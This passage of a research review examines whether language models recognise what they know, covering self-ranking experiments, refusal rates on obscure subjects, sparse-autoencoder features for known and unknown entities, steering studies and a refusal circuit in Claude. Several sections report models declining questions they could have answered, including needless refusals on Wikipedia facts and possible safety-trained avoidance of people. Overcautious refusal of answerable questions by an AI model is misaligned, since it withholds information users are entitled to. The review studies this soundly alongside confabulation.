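Li and Shi tested whether models know which subjects they know best. They chose 400 real entities, from barely recognized to famous, and invented 30 more. They presented 3,350 pairs of entities, with short descriptions, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to pick the entity about which they knew the larger number of specific, verifiable facts, or reply that they knew both equally well or recognized neither.

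To turn these choices into a ranking, Li and Shi used a version of the Bradley–Terry model, a method that also serves to rank chess players from the results of their games. It gives each entity a strength *s*, so that, leaving ties aside,

P(A chosen over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1, the model should choose A three times out of four. The method finds the strengths that best fit all the choices, and these strengths give the model's ranking of its own knowledge.

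These rankings correlated at about 0.6 with general fame and at about 0 with each model's own record of stating facts, and they agreed with one another at about 0.90. Li and Shi conclude that when a model is asked what it knows, its answer reflects which names are generally famous, not its own knowledge.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the correlations suggest. A model's record measured how much of a reference answer the model covered in a single reply, and some reference answers are harder to cover than others. Li and Shi say that these scores do not measure how deeply a model knows one entity compared with another. A correlation near zero could therefore result from the way the record was measured.

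Models from different vendors may also produce similar rankings because they learned from similar text. The same names would then be familiar to all of them, and each model could reach much the same ranking from its own familiarity alone. Kandpal and colleagues found that ranking trivia questions by the number of supporting documents gave very similar results across five large training datasets, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. We therefore can't tell from the models' rankings whether a model is reporting how famous a name is or its own recognition of it.

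A better test uses pairs where the model had shown that it knew only one of the two entities. The models chose the one they knew in 63% to 74% of these pairs and the one they didn't know in 9% to 14%. In most of the rest, they said they recognized neither. The entity they knew was usually the more famous one, but in 109 cases across the three models it was the less famous one. A judge that relied on general fame would have chosen the wrong entity in all 109, but the models did so in at most 9%. GPT-5.5 chose the entity it knew in 65% of its cases, and the other two models did so in 36% of theirs. They mostly abstained in the rest.

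The numbers are small and the gap in fame was sometimes slight, but the results are evidence against the idea that models only repeat a name's general reputation. They are still consistent with the familiarity reading, because a model that knows nothing about a famous person may also fail to recognize the name.

The models claimed to know an invented entity better than one they really knew in only one of 684 pairs. When both entities were invented, the models replied that they recognized neither in at least 95% of cases. In this test, they were more likely to deny knowledge they had than to claim knowledge they lacked.

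### Declining to answer about obscure subjects

If familiarity decides whether a model answers, the model should also decline some questions it could answer. Fu and colleagues call this misjudgment an omission. Omissions are hard to count because a model that abstains gives no answer to check.

Models decline to answer more often when the subject is less popular. In Li and Shi's test on news events, the refusal rate was 12% for the least-viewed tenth of events and 1% for the most-viewed tenth. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that includes questions based on Wikipedia, found that Llama and Claude models refused most often on the hardest questions, which were about little-known facts. It counts refusals to answer the Wikipedia-based questions as false refusals, since a model has probably seen Wikipedia in training. False refusal rates ranged from 4% for GPT-4o to 83% for the smallest Llama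 3.1 model.

Many of those refusals may have been justified, because a fact can appear in a model's training data without the model being able to recall it. Comparing two models gives a rough idea of how many were not. The largest Llama 3.1 model refused 57% of the questions and was wrong on 27% of those it answered, so it answered about 32% of all questions correctly. GPT-4o, which hardly ever refused, answered 53% correctly. If the Llama model could have done as well by always answering, it missed correct answers on about 21% of the questions, and more than a third of its refusals were needless. But always answering would also have produced many more wrong answers, since GPT-4o was wrong on 45% of the questions it attempted.

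*Beyond Questions* offers more direct evidence because it tested the same model on the same subjects under different settings. Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of 500 subjects with little reasoning, and for only 15 with a lot of reasoning. Its recall rose from 0.17 to 0.31, so with little reasoning it must have left out facts it could retrieve with more. However, its precision fell from 0.71 to 0.54, so the extra statements were less reliable.

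A model can abstain for reasons other than a subject's obscurity. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for no more than 16 of 100 subjects of any other kind. The designers suspect that safety training has made it less likely to discuss individuals. If so, some of its abstentions about little-known people don't depend on whether it recognizes them.

Whether a model declines to answer also depends on the type of fact and the form of the request. *The Future of Facts* (2026) tested models on lottery results, basketball and financial markets. When asked to produce a fact, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused most often about lotteries, where it did worst, and least often about markets, where it did best. Two smaller Gemini models never refused. When asked to check a stated fact, no model refused. A subject would seem equally familiar in both tasks, so something besides familiarity must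 also affect whether these models decline.

### Correct answers that a model fails to state

A model may also hold traces of a correct answer while giving a wrong one. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for such traces in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each model 500 PopQA questions and examined its failures, the 358 to 426 questions on which it did not rank the first token of the correct answer highest. These failures can include correct answers, because an accepted alternative name may begin with a different token.

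For each failure, they converted the hidden states from the middle layers into scores for possible next tokens, as the model does at its last layer. They then compared the score of the correct answer's first token with those of the first tokens of up to eight answers to other questions about the same relation. For a question about someone's birthplace, these were other birthplaces. They called the correct answer readable if its first token scored higher than all the others.

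By this measure, the correct answer was readable in 23% to 42% of the failures, depending on the model. A probe trained to pick out correct answers found it in 27% to 31%. Some of these successes would be luck, since a random guess between the correct answer and eight competitors would be right one time in nine. A probe trained on random labels found the correct answer in 10% to 15% of the failures. The first probe exceeded this by 14 to 21 percentage points, which is a better estimate of how often the model carried real information about the answer. The three methods often disagreed about which answers were readable, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of the failures.

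A model may be unable to give an answer even when that answer is readable. Ruscio and Thompson edited the last hidden state to push it toward the first token of the correct answer, as strongly as in the model's typical successes. The edit made that token the top prediction in 83% to 92% of the failures, but only 31% to 38% then ended in a fully correct answer. Even these cases do not show that the model knew the answer, because the researchers had to know it to make the edit. Failures with readable answers were no easier to repair than the others.

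Their comparison of prompts is stronger evidence that a model can have an answer and fail to give it. For 18 to 45 cases per model, they found two prompt formats for the same question, one that led to the correct answer and one where the model did not rank the answer's first token highest. They copied a hidden state from the successful run into a late layer of the failed one. The model then ranked the correct first token highest in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the hidden state came from a different question. These experiments measured which token a model ranked highest, not whether it declined to answer, so they don't measure how often models refuse needlessly. But the subject was the same in both runs, so its popularity could not have predicted which one would succeed.

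## Features inside models that mark a name as known or unknown

The fourth premise of the familiarity reading is that an internal signal that the model recognizes the subject helps determine whether it answers. The best-known evidence comes from Ferrando and colleagues, who searched Gemma 2 for features that are active only on names the model knows, or only on names it doesn't. They then altered these features to see whether the model's answers changed.

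### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A hidden state in the smaller Gemma 2 model, which has 2 billion parameters, is a list of 2,304 numbers. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds it from its dictionary of features in two steps:

a = JumpReLU(x · W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a · W_dec + b_dec

Here x is the hidden state, and the autoencoder learns the W and b terms in training. The first step gives every feature an activation. The JumpReLU function sets an activation to zero if it falls below that feature's threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so most activations are zero for any one hidden state. The second step uses the features with nonzero activations to rebuild the hidden state as x̂. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature. If only features 12 and 40 are active, with activations of 3 and 1.5, x̂ is 3 times the direction of feature 12, plus 1.5 times the direction of feature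 40, plus b_dec.

Training adjusts the autoencoder to make this quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of nonzero activations)

The first term penalizes a poor copy of the hidden state, and the second penalizes using many features. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate copy. Training doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. Ferrando and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a published set of sparse autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2. These autoencoders were trained on the base model, which has only been pretrained.

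### Finding features for known and unknown names

The dataset came from Wikidata and covered 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. The researchers gave the model statements to complete, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and checked its completions against Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got none right.

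They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. For each feature they computed a separation score:

known score = share of known entities where it is active − share of unknown entities where it is active

A feature's known score is the share of known entities it is active on minus the share of unknown ones, so a feature active on 80% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.75. The unknown score is the same difference with the sign reversed. To find features that worked for every type of entity, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. They left out features active on more than 2% of tokens in random text.

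Some features separated known from unknown entities across all four types. In the smaller model, the scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and leveled off. The known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity feature was active on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". These names keep most of the original wording, so the features can't be responding only to the topic or the type of name.

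The researchers also tested the features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, the unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles and the known-entity feature on 6%. The figures were 55% and 22% in the larger, 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and 76% and 13% in Llama 3.1 8B. In all three models the unknown-entity feature was active on more titles, as expected for new songs, but many individual titles did not fit this pattern. Some of these exceptions may not be errors, since a new song can share its title with an older one.

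### Steering the model toward declining or answering

In the steering experiments, the researchers asked the chat models 100 questions about unknown entities and counted the replies that contained a standard phrase for declining. They added a feature, scaled to about twice the usual size of the hidden state, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's turn.

Adding the unknown-entity feature raised the smaller model's refusal rate to close to 100% for all four entity types. It also caused refusals for famous names. The model normally answered that LeBron James was born in Akron, Ohio, but with the feature added, it replied that it could not provide personal details such as birthplaces. Adding the known-entity feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it could cause hallucinations. The unmodified model declined to say when Wilson Brown, an invented player,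 was born. With the known-entity feature added, it called him a baseball player and gave his birthday as August 1, 1994.

The effect depends on the steering strength. Without steering, the model placed the birth of Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to it, in Berlin. At strengths from 200 to 400, it declined to answer. At 500 it called him a soccer player, and from 700 upward its output was a request for the correct spelling, an incorrect name or garbled text.

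Adding a feature shows what it can do when it is unusually strong. To test whether refusals depend on the unknown-entity direction, the researchers also removed it. They edited every weight matrix that writes to the hidden states, subtracting the part of its output along that direction, and refusals fell sharply. The larger Gemma 2 model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects, though in Llama adding the known-entity feature did not reduce refusals.

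The features came from the base model, but they also affected whether the chat model refused to answer. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training reuses a recognition signal from pretraining. Anthropic researchers described a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for known names suppress the model's default tendency to decline to answer.

### How the features affect recall

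The features also influence whether the model looks up facts about the name. Ferrando and colleagues first used activation patching to locate the components that carry such facts. They copied a hidden state from a prompt about LeBron James into the same position in a prompt about Wilson Brown, and measured how far the prediction moved toward "Lakers". They did the same with the outputs of individual attention heads. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, they found two heads that extract attributes. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head promoted words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the other "NBA" and "basketball".

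Both heads gave more attention to the last token of a name when the entity was known. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced that attention, even for known names, and adding the known-entity feature increased it. The researchers compared these changes with the effects of ten random features. The known-entity feature raised average attention significantly more than any of the ten in both Gemma 2 models, and more than seven of them in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered it significantly more than nine of the ten in the smaller Gemma 2 model and all ten in Llama, but only one in the larger Gemma 2 model, where the second-best unknown-entity feature lowered it more than nine did.

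These results make the steering experiments harder to interpret. If the heads attend less to a name, the model probably has more trouble retrieving facts about it. After steering, the recognition signal may therefore trigger a refusal directly, or it may block recall, and the model may then refuse because it has no answer. In the second case, the refusal would depend on whether the model can retrieve the answer, and familiarity would influence the refusal by affecting recall.

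Ferrando and colleagues also asked the models directly, with prompts of the form "Are you sure you know the movie …? Answer yes or no." Gemma 2 tended to answer "yes" even for unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity feature to prompts about known names weakened this tendency, and adding the known-entity feature to prompts about unknown names strengthened it slightly. The features influenced the model's answer, but not enough to make it accurate. By contrast, the much newer models that Li and Shi tested hardly ever claimed to know an invented entity better than a real one they knew.

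### Whether the features track familiarity or retrievability

We can't determine from the labels whether the features represent only exposure to a name or how much the model can recall about it, because the entities about which a model can recall several facts are mostly ones that appeared often in its training text. Either kind of feature would therefore score well. Entities about which the model recalled exactly one fact might have helped distinguish the two, but the researchers had discarded them.

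In a prompt like "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the features also can't reflect which fact is needed to complete the prompt, because the model processes the title before "was directed by".

A simpler possibility is that the features respond to how predictable a name's tokens are, since the last word of a famous title is easy to guess from the words before it. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found almost no correlation between the features' activations and token probability. The highest correlation was 0.067, for the known-entity feature in the smaller Gemma 2 model, and the correlation for the unknown-entity feature was zero. But the known-entity feature was active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a feature so rarely active can't correlate strongly with a quantity that varies across all tokens, so the low correlation is weak evidence against this possibility.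 If the feature were simply on or off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that tokens where it was on were almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable on average than the rest. A comparison restricted to names would be more informative.

One result from the same work seems to count against the familiarity reading. The researchers looked for features that predict whether an answer will be wrong, this time in the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B. They excluded questions the model declined, and all questions about basketball players because it declined nearly all of them. They measured activations at a marker that opens the model's turn. By then the model has processed the whole question, so a feature can reflect which fact the question asks for. They chose the feature whose average activation differed most reliably between right and wrong answers across films, cities and songs.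 It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the feature was active where information was missing, as in a report that the cause of a fire remained under investigation.

The model therefore had an internal signal of likely error on questions it went on to answer. But a feature that tracked only familiarity could have produced the same AUROC. Suppose that all the right answers are about known entities, while 60% of the wrong answers are about unknown entities and 40% are about known ones. A feature that only separated known from unknown entities, and did so perfectly, would correctly rank 60% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer and tie on the other 40%, for an AUROC of 0.80. An AUROC for known entities alone would be a much better test. Ferrando and colleagues did not report one, though they plotted errors about known and unknown entities separately.

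### Whether models use the features under ordinary conditions

Steering with a vector twice the size of the hidden state may trigger processes that the model never uses on normal text. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this with the same two features in the smaller Gemma 2 chat model. They first reproduced the original findings. On 800 entities not used to select the features, the known-entity feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity feature did so with an AUROC of 0.75. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities.

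They then set the unknown-entity feature to a value near the top of its range on normal text, only at the last token of the name. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from no change. When they set the feature at that token to the far higher value produced by the original steering, abstention rose by 12 points. The full procedure raised it by 46 points, so a large part of the original effect probably came from also steering the tokens after the name.

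Another test paired questions about known and unknown entities. Che and Li copied the feature's value from the question about the unknown entity into the question about the known one, and measured

share transferred = rise in abstention after copying / natural difference in abstention

In 148 pairs, the model abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown entities. Copying the unknown-entity feature transferred 12% of that difference, or about 3 points, and copying the known-entity feature transferred 5%. Copying them in the opposite direction, to see how much abstention would disappear, removed 7% and 20%, respectively. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero.

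In their test with alternative names, the model was 11 points more accurate when a question used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". The common name also raised the value of the known-entity feature. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the alias recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, but copying only the feature's value recovered none. Something other than this feature at that position therefore helped the model retrieve the answer.

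Che and Li's findings appear to conflict with those of Ferrando and colleagues, who saw refusals fall sharply when they removed the unknown-entity direction. One likely explanation is that Ferrando and colleagues removed it from every layer and every token, while Che and Li changed a single position. In a separate check on a direction for refusing instructions, Che and Li found that removing it at one position lowered refusals by 6 points, compared with 45 points when they removed it everywhere.

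A single feature may capture only part of the model's recognition signal, so Che and Li repeated the tests with a broader direction, the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value along this direction from the unknown entity to the known one transferred 89% of the natural difference in abstention, but copying it from the known entity to the unknown one removed only 7%. In Gemma 2, the first change transferred 27% and the second removed 61%. Normal variation in recognition can therefore change whether a model abstains, which supports the fourth premise. The Llama result also suggests that other parts of the model carry enough information to keep it abstaining when this signal changes at one position.

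Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a wider gap between detecting unknown names and controlling refusals in the same Gemma 2 model. A probe separated questions about 50 real entities from questions about 50 invented ones, such as the country "Norlandia", with an AUROC of 1.00 from layer 5 onward. The output of a single attention head also separated common real entities from obscure ones with an AUROC of 0.99, so the signal was not only a reaction to made-up spelling. Amplifying one feature by up to 50 times did not change refusals, even though the feature was active on 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. The average difference between hidden states for real and invented entities detected invented ones perfectly, but steering with it made the model refuse less often and fabricate more.

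Galeone and colleagues also measured the angle between a direction that detects invented entities and one that produces refusals. The cosine of the angle was 0.12, and it stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. A cosine of 1 would mean the directions were identical, and 0 would mean they were perpendicular. They warn that this number doesn't predict whether a behavior can be steered, so the failed interventions are better evidence than the angle. However, the amplified feature was in layer 22, several layers after the features Ferrando and colleagues used, which may be too late to affect the decision.

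*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) broke down a refusal direction in another small model into sparse autoencoder features. These had more to do with manner (hedging, formal politeness and apology) than with knowledge. Only one of them produced the opening word that carried the causal effect. No feature in the autoencoder's dictionary marked an invented answer.

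### Other models and other languages

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, also found recognition features in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained to reason before answering. The best single feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81, and the signal again peaked in the middle layers. A probe reached 0.89, but the difference could be due to chance. According to Che and Li, steering with one feature in that replication did not improve calibration, and removing several at once increased hallucination.

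In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) trained probes on twelve models to separate famous Polish entities from invented ones, then tested whether the probes' scores rose with Wikipedia page views among real entities. The dataset had 1,200 real entities and 240 invented ones. The average rank correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57 in models with extensive Polish training, but no higher than 0.11 in the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models. Developers had built two of the Polish models by training Mistral NeMo and Llama 3.1 further on Polish text, which raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.19 to 0.36, respectively. The entities' popularity was the same for every model, so the probes must have picked up something about each model's own exposure to them. The signal therefore reflects familiarity and not just popularity, although in Polish models it is a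 much weaker indicator of whether an answer will be correct.

The signal also persists when the question is in another language. Brzezinka trained probes on Polish questions and tested them on English questions about the same entities, and vice versa. The probes kept 96% to 101% of their AUROC. On entities they had not seen, they kept 98% to 100% in the Bielik models but only 74% to 93% in Gemma 4. The names were the same in both languages, so the experiment doesn't show that the signal persists when a name is written in another script. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) also found that probes could transfer between languages, using signals of what a model knows in its middle and upper-middle layers.

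Gemma-4-12B was the only one of Brzezinka's twelve models that declined questions without special prompting. Steering along a familiarity direction at a single layer moved its refusal rate between 24% and 100% for well-known entities, and between 73% and 0% for unknown ones. Without steering, the model declined to describe seven of 42 well-known athletes, mostly those with the weakest familiarity signals (AUROC 0.96). Among obscure and invented athletes, the same signal barely predicted which ones the model would decline to describe, but hidden states in late layers did predict this. Familiarity may therefore explain refusals about famous people better than it explains whether the model guesses or declines when a name is unfamiliar.

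Other researchers have tried to use such directions. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder extracted directions associated with fabricated facts about unknown entities and used them to steer a model's behavior with little disruption. In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues trained the effect of steering into the model's weights, so the model doesn't need to be steered while it runs.

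### Detecting invented entities in long answers

The features described so far respond to the name in a question. In a long answer, a model also produces names, dates and citations of its own, any of which may be invented. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to flag the invented ones as the model writes them. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for each entity in thousands of answers and label it as supported or not. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labeling system caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

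The probe gives each token a score, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers repeatedly. A version trained together with small additions to the model's weights reached 0.90 on long answers and 0.98 on TriviaQA. Wrong answers to trivia questions are often real names, so a detector that checked only whether a name exists would probably do worse. The probes also predicted wrong answers to mathematics problems, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.88, although they were trained only on entities. The trivia and mathematics results suggest that the probes detect more than unfamiliar names.

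The probes may draw largely on the general knowledge of the model reading the text, rather than on what the writing model knows about itself. Obeso and colleagues tested each model's probe on text written by other models, and its AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's text. The probe has no access to the hidden states of another model that wrote the text, so it must rely on the reading model's internal representation of the text. Consistent with this, probes on larger models did better, and all the probes detected smaller models' errors more easily.

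The probes are also too inaccurate for most practical uses. In long answers, the best probes caught about 70% of invented entities while wrongly flagging 10% of supported ones. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of questions and answered fewer than 30% of those correctly. Stopping the model whenever a token's probe score crossed a threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. Many factual errors also involve a false relationship between real entities, so there is no invented entity for the probe to detect.

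## How recognizing a name can switch off a refusal

The experiments on Gemma 2 show that recognition features can affect whether a model declines to answer, but not the steps in between. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces some of those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

The researchers started with an invented athlete, Michael Batkin. When the model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked it, as an assistant, which sport Batkin plays, it apologized and said it could find no definitive record of him. Pretraining favors guessing, so they looked for a circuit, a set of features that act on one another, that prevents guessing in the assistant.

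### What an attribution graph is

An attribution graph is a diagram whose nodes are the features that lead a model to produce a particular word. Its links show how strongly each feature raises or lowers the activity of later ones.

To draw such graphs, Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku that process information within each token's position. This replacement uses 30 million features, many of which people can interpret. They took the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, from the original model, and added a correction wherever the replacement's numbers differed from the original's. Then they worked backward from a word, such as the first word of an apology, to find which features contributed to it. They dropped the weak contributions and manually grouped features with related meanings.

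The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, the researchers strengthened or weakened a group of features in Claude and checked whether the other features and the reply changed as the graph predicted. They found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successful ones. These cases can show that a mechanism exists, but not how often Claude relies on it.

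### Why the model declines about Batkin and answers about Jordan

In the graph for the Batkin question, sports features push the model toward naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features has a stronger effect, and the model apologizes instead. The "can't answer" features are also active in other text where an assistant corrects the premise of a question or says it has too little information.

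Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and an assistant switch on the "can't answer" group, so the model is inclined to decline by default. A group of unfamiliar-name features adds to this inclination. The pieces of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names activate these features, so they too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears. Lindsey and colleagues named them for their role in the circuit, although in ordinary text they respond to surnames in general.

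The model answers "Basketball" when the same question is about Michael Jordan. Features specific to Jordan activate a group of known-entity and known-answer features, which respond to questions about people and things the model probably knows. Both this group and the Jordan features suppress the "can't answer" features. The "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name groups were at most 10% as active for Jordan as for Batkin.

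The researchers then changed each group's activity in turn. The table shows the probabilities that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports for the start of the reply. Strengths are multiples of the group's ordinary activity, and a negative strength pushes that activity below zero.

| Question about | Group changed | Strength | Start of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | – | A refusal, 99.7% |
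| Batkin | Known answer | +5 | "Chess", 51%; a refusal, 9% |
| Batkin | Can't answer | −10 | "Chess", 39% |
| Batkin | Unfamiliar name | −20 | "Chess", 88% |
| Jordan | None | – | "Basketball", 99.9% |
| Jordan | Known answer | −20 | A bracket before words such as "Hypothetical", 91% |
| Jordan | Can't answer | +20 | A refusal, 54%; "Basketball", 34% |
| Jordan | Unfamiliar name | +20 | "Basketball", 99% |

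Most of these results fit the proposed circuit. Strengthening the known-answer features made the model invent a sport for Batkin, and weakening them made it noncommittal about Jordan. But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make it decline to answer about Jordan at any strength that didn't break the model. One possible reason is that the known-answer features stayed fully active and kept suppressing the refusal. Another is that the link from unfamiliar names to refusal is weaker than it appears in the graph. Ferrando and colleagues, by contrast, could produce refusals about famous names in Gemma 2.

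The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they identified only part of the mechanism. Che and Li's experiments with Gemma are another reason for caution, because much of the effect of strong steering disappeared when they kept a feature within its normal range at the name.

### Two researchers and their papers

The next two questions asked for a paper by a named researcher. When the researcher was Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, the model replied that it could not confidently name one. The "can't answer" features were active, supported by the assistant features and two features for unfamiliar names, and none of the known-answer features were.

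Strengthening the known-answer features changed the reply in stages. With the features at five times their ordinary activity, the model described Batson as a researcher who had written several papers, but still declined to give a title. At 15 times, it called him an American author and credited him with "The Batson Principle", an invented work about business ethics. The intervention only removed what had been stopping the model from guessing, without adding any information about Batson.

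The last question was about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. The model credited him with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan question were active again, though more weakly, and they suppressed the unfamiliar-name and "can't answer" features. When the researchers substantially weakened the known-entity and known-answer features, the suppressed features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer, though it still said that Karpathy had written many influential papers.

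The model had recognized the name but had not retrieved one of his papers, and partial recognition was enough to prevent a refusal. A simplified version of the circuit, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen:

"can't answer" activity = default + unfamiliar name − recognition, or 0 if the result is negative

Suppose the default contributes 3 and negative totals become 0. For Batkin, the unfamiliar name adds 5 and recognition subtracts 2, which leaves 6, and the model declines. For Jordan, the name adds nothing and recognition subtracts 12, so the total of -9 becomes 0. For Karpathy, the name adds 1 and recognition subtracts 5, so the total of -1 also becomes 0. The model recognizes Karpathy less strongly than Jordan, but this doesn't affect the refusal because both results are 0.

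However, partial activity in the known-answer group doesn't always prevent a refusal. For Batkin, the group was 28% as active as for Jordan, and the model still declined to answer. Features specific to a person may account for some of the difference, as they did for Jordan.

The model could retrieve a correct answer about Karpathy's papers, although a more famous title came first. One of its replies in these experiments begins with the same false claim, but then attributes that paper mainly to other people and names "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-write. This suggests that the recognition signal correctly indicated that the model could name a paper by Karpathy, and that the error arose in selecting which title to give.

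### Whether a "known answer" feature tracks more than the name

The label "known answer" suggests a feature that responds to whether the model has the particular fact a question asks for, and the circuit could in principle contain one. In these questions, unlike in Ferrando and colleagues' statements, the model reads "Which sport" or "Name one paper" before the name, so even a feature at the name could reflect both the name and the requested fact.

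The four examples can't establish whether the feature responds to the requested fact as well as the name. Batkin and Jordan appear in the same question about sports, and Batson and Karpathy in the same question about papers. Only the person changes within each pair, so a feature that responded only to the name could produce the same pattern. The weaker activity for Karpathy could mean either that the model recognized him less strongly than Jordan or that it had less access to his papers than to Jordan's sport.

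A feature that activates before the attention heads extract an answer cannot indicate whether the extraction succeeded. It could still reflect a learned estimate, for instance that the model can usually name the sport a famous athlete plays.

A better test would keep the names fixed and vary the facts. Asking about Jordan's sport and then about his first schoolteacher would not be enough, because the second question sounds obscure whoever it is about. The test needs two people whom the model recognizes about equally well. Suppose the model can give the first person's birthplace but not their spouse, and the second person's spouse but not their birthplace. Researchers could then measure the feature's activity on all four questions and calculate

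D = (first, birthplace) + (second, spouse) − (first, spouse) − (second, birthplace)

The first two terms are for the questions the model can answer. If the feature's value is only the sum of a contribution from the name and one from the type of question, both contributions cancel. For example, if the names contribute 5 and 4, a birthplace question 2 and a spouse question 1, D is 7 + 5 − 6 − 6 = 0. If having the answer adds 3 to each of the first two terms, D becomes 10 + 8 − 6 − 6 = 6. An average D clearly above zero over many such pairs would be evidence that the feature tracks something about the answer as well as the name.

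Researchers would also have to show that the model uses this information. They could take two questions about the same person, one the model can answer and one it can't, copy the feature's activity from the first into the second, and see whether the model declines less often. Because the copied value would occur naturally, this would avoid the problem of unusually strong steering.

### Searches for the same circuit in other models

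Later studies have often found the recognition part of this circuit, but how it connects to refusal varies. *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B* found shared entity features across layers 4 to 10. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Steering also worked on this wrong answer, so the mechanism evidently doesn't depend on the stored fact being true.

Galeone and colleagues found that the same Gemma model often answered questions about names it had recognized as invented. It fabricated answers to about 70% of their questions about invented entities. Steering worked better when they turned the direction that detects invented entities 15 degrees toward the one that produces refusals. The model then declined 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of those with more plausible ones, while wrongly declining 1.8% of questions about real things.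 Post-training doesn't seem to have brought the two original directions closer together, since the angle between them barely changed.

In Vicentino's experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, steering one recognition feature did not affect refusals. Removing 200 features at once raised wrong answers about known entities from 62% to 77% and reduced correct answers from 8% to zero.

There is better evidence of a link in a smaller Qwen model. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) wrote pairs of questions that differed only in whether the entity was real, such as the novel *Pride and Prejudice* or an invented one called *Starlight Reverie*. They computed the average difference between Qwen3-4B's hidden states for the two kinds of question. Adding this difference in the middle layers made the model decline more often, and subtracting it made the model decline less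 often, while random directions had no effect. Directions computed from ambiguous questions and from harmful requests also affected refusals about invented entities, which suggests that the three kinds of refusal share a component. But the researchers took the hidden states from the end of the question, where the model may already be preparing to decline, so the direction could represent the coming refusal more than the recognition that led to it.

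Declining may not be the default in every model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes Qwen3-1.7B as answering by default and refusing only when something triggers a refusal. The model declined 147 of 784 questions, all of them about events after its training data ended. Nearly all the questions about such events mention a year. The model declined none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, though it got about two-thirds of them wrong. Its refusals therefore seem to depend on a recent date rather than an unfamiliar subject.

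Steering this model had much the same result as the experiment with Batson. Steering it away from refusal turned 77% of a sample of refusals into wrong answers, but left 93% of a sample of correct answers correct. Removing the refusal did not give the model the facts it had failed to produce.

The same work groups Llama 3.2 3B with Claude and Gemma, because Llama declined 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly. That is weak evidence for a circuit like Claude's, since Llama might also be reacting to the year in the question. The same work describes declining as Gemma 2's default, but Gemma fabricated most of its answers in Galeone and colleagues' test, so a default of declining does not guarantee frequent refusals.

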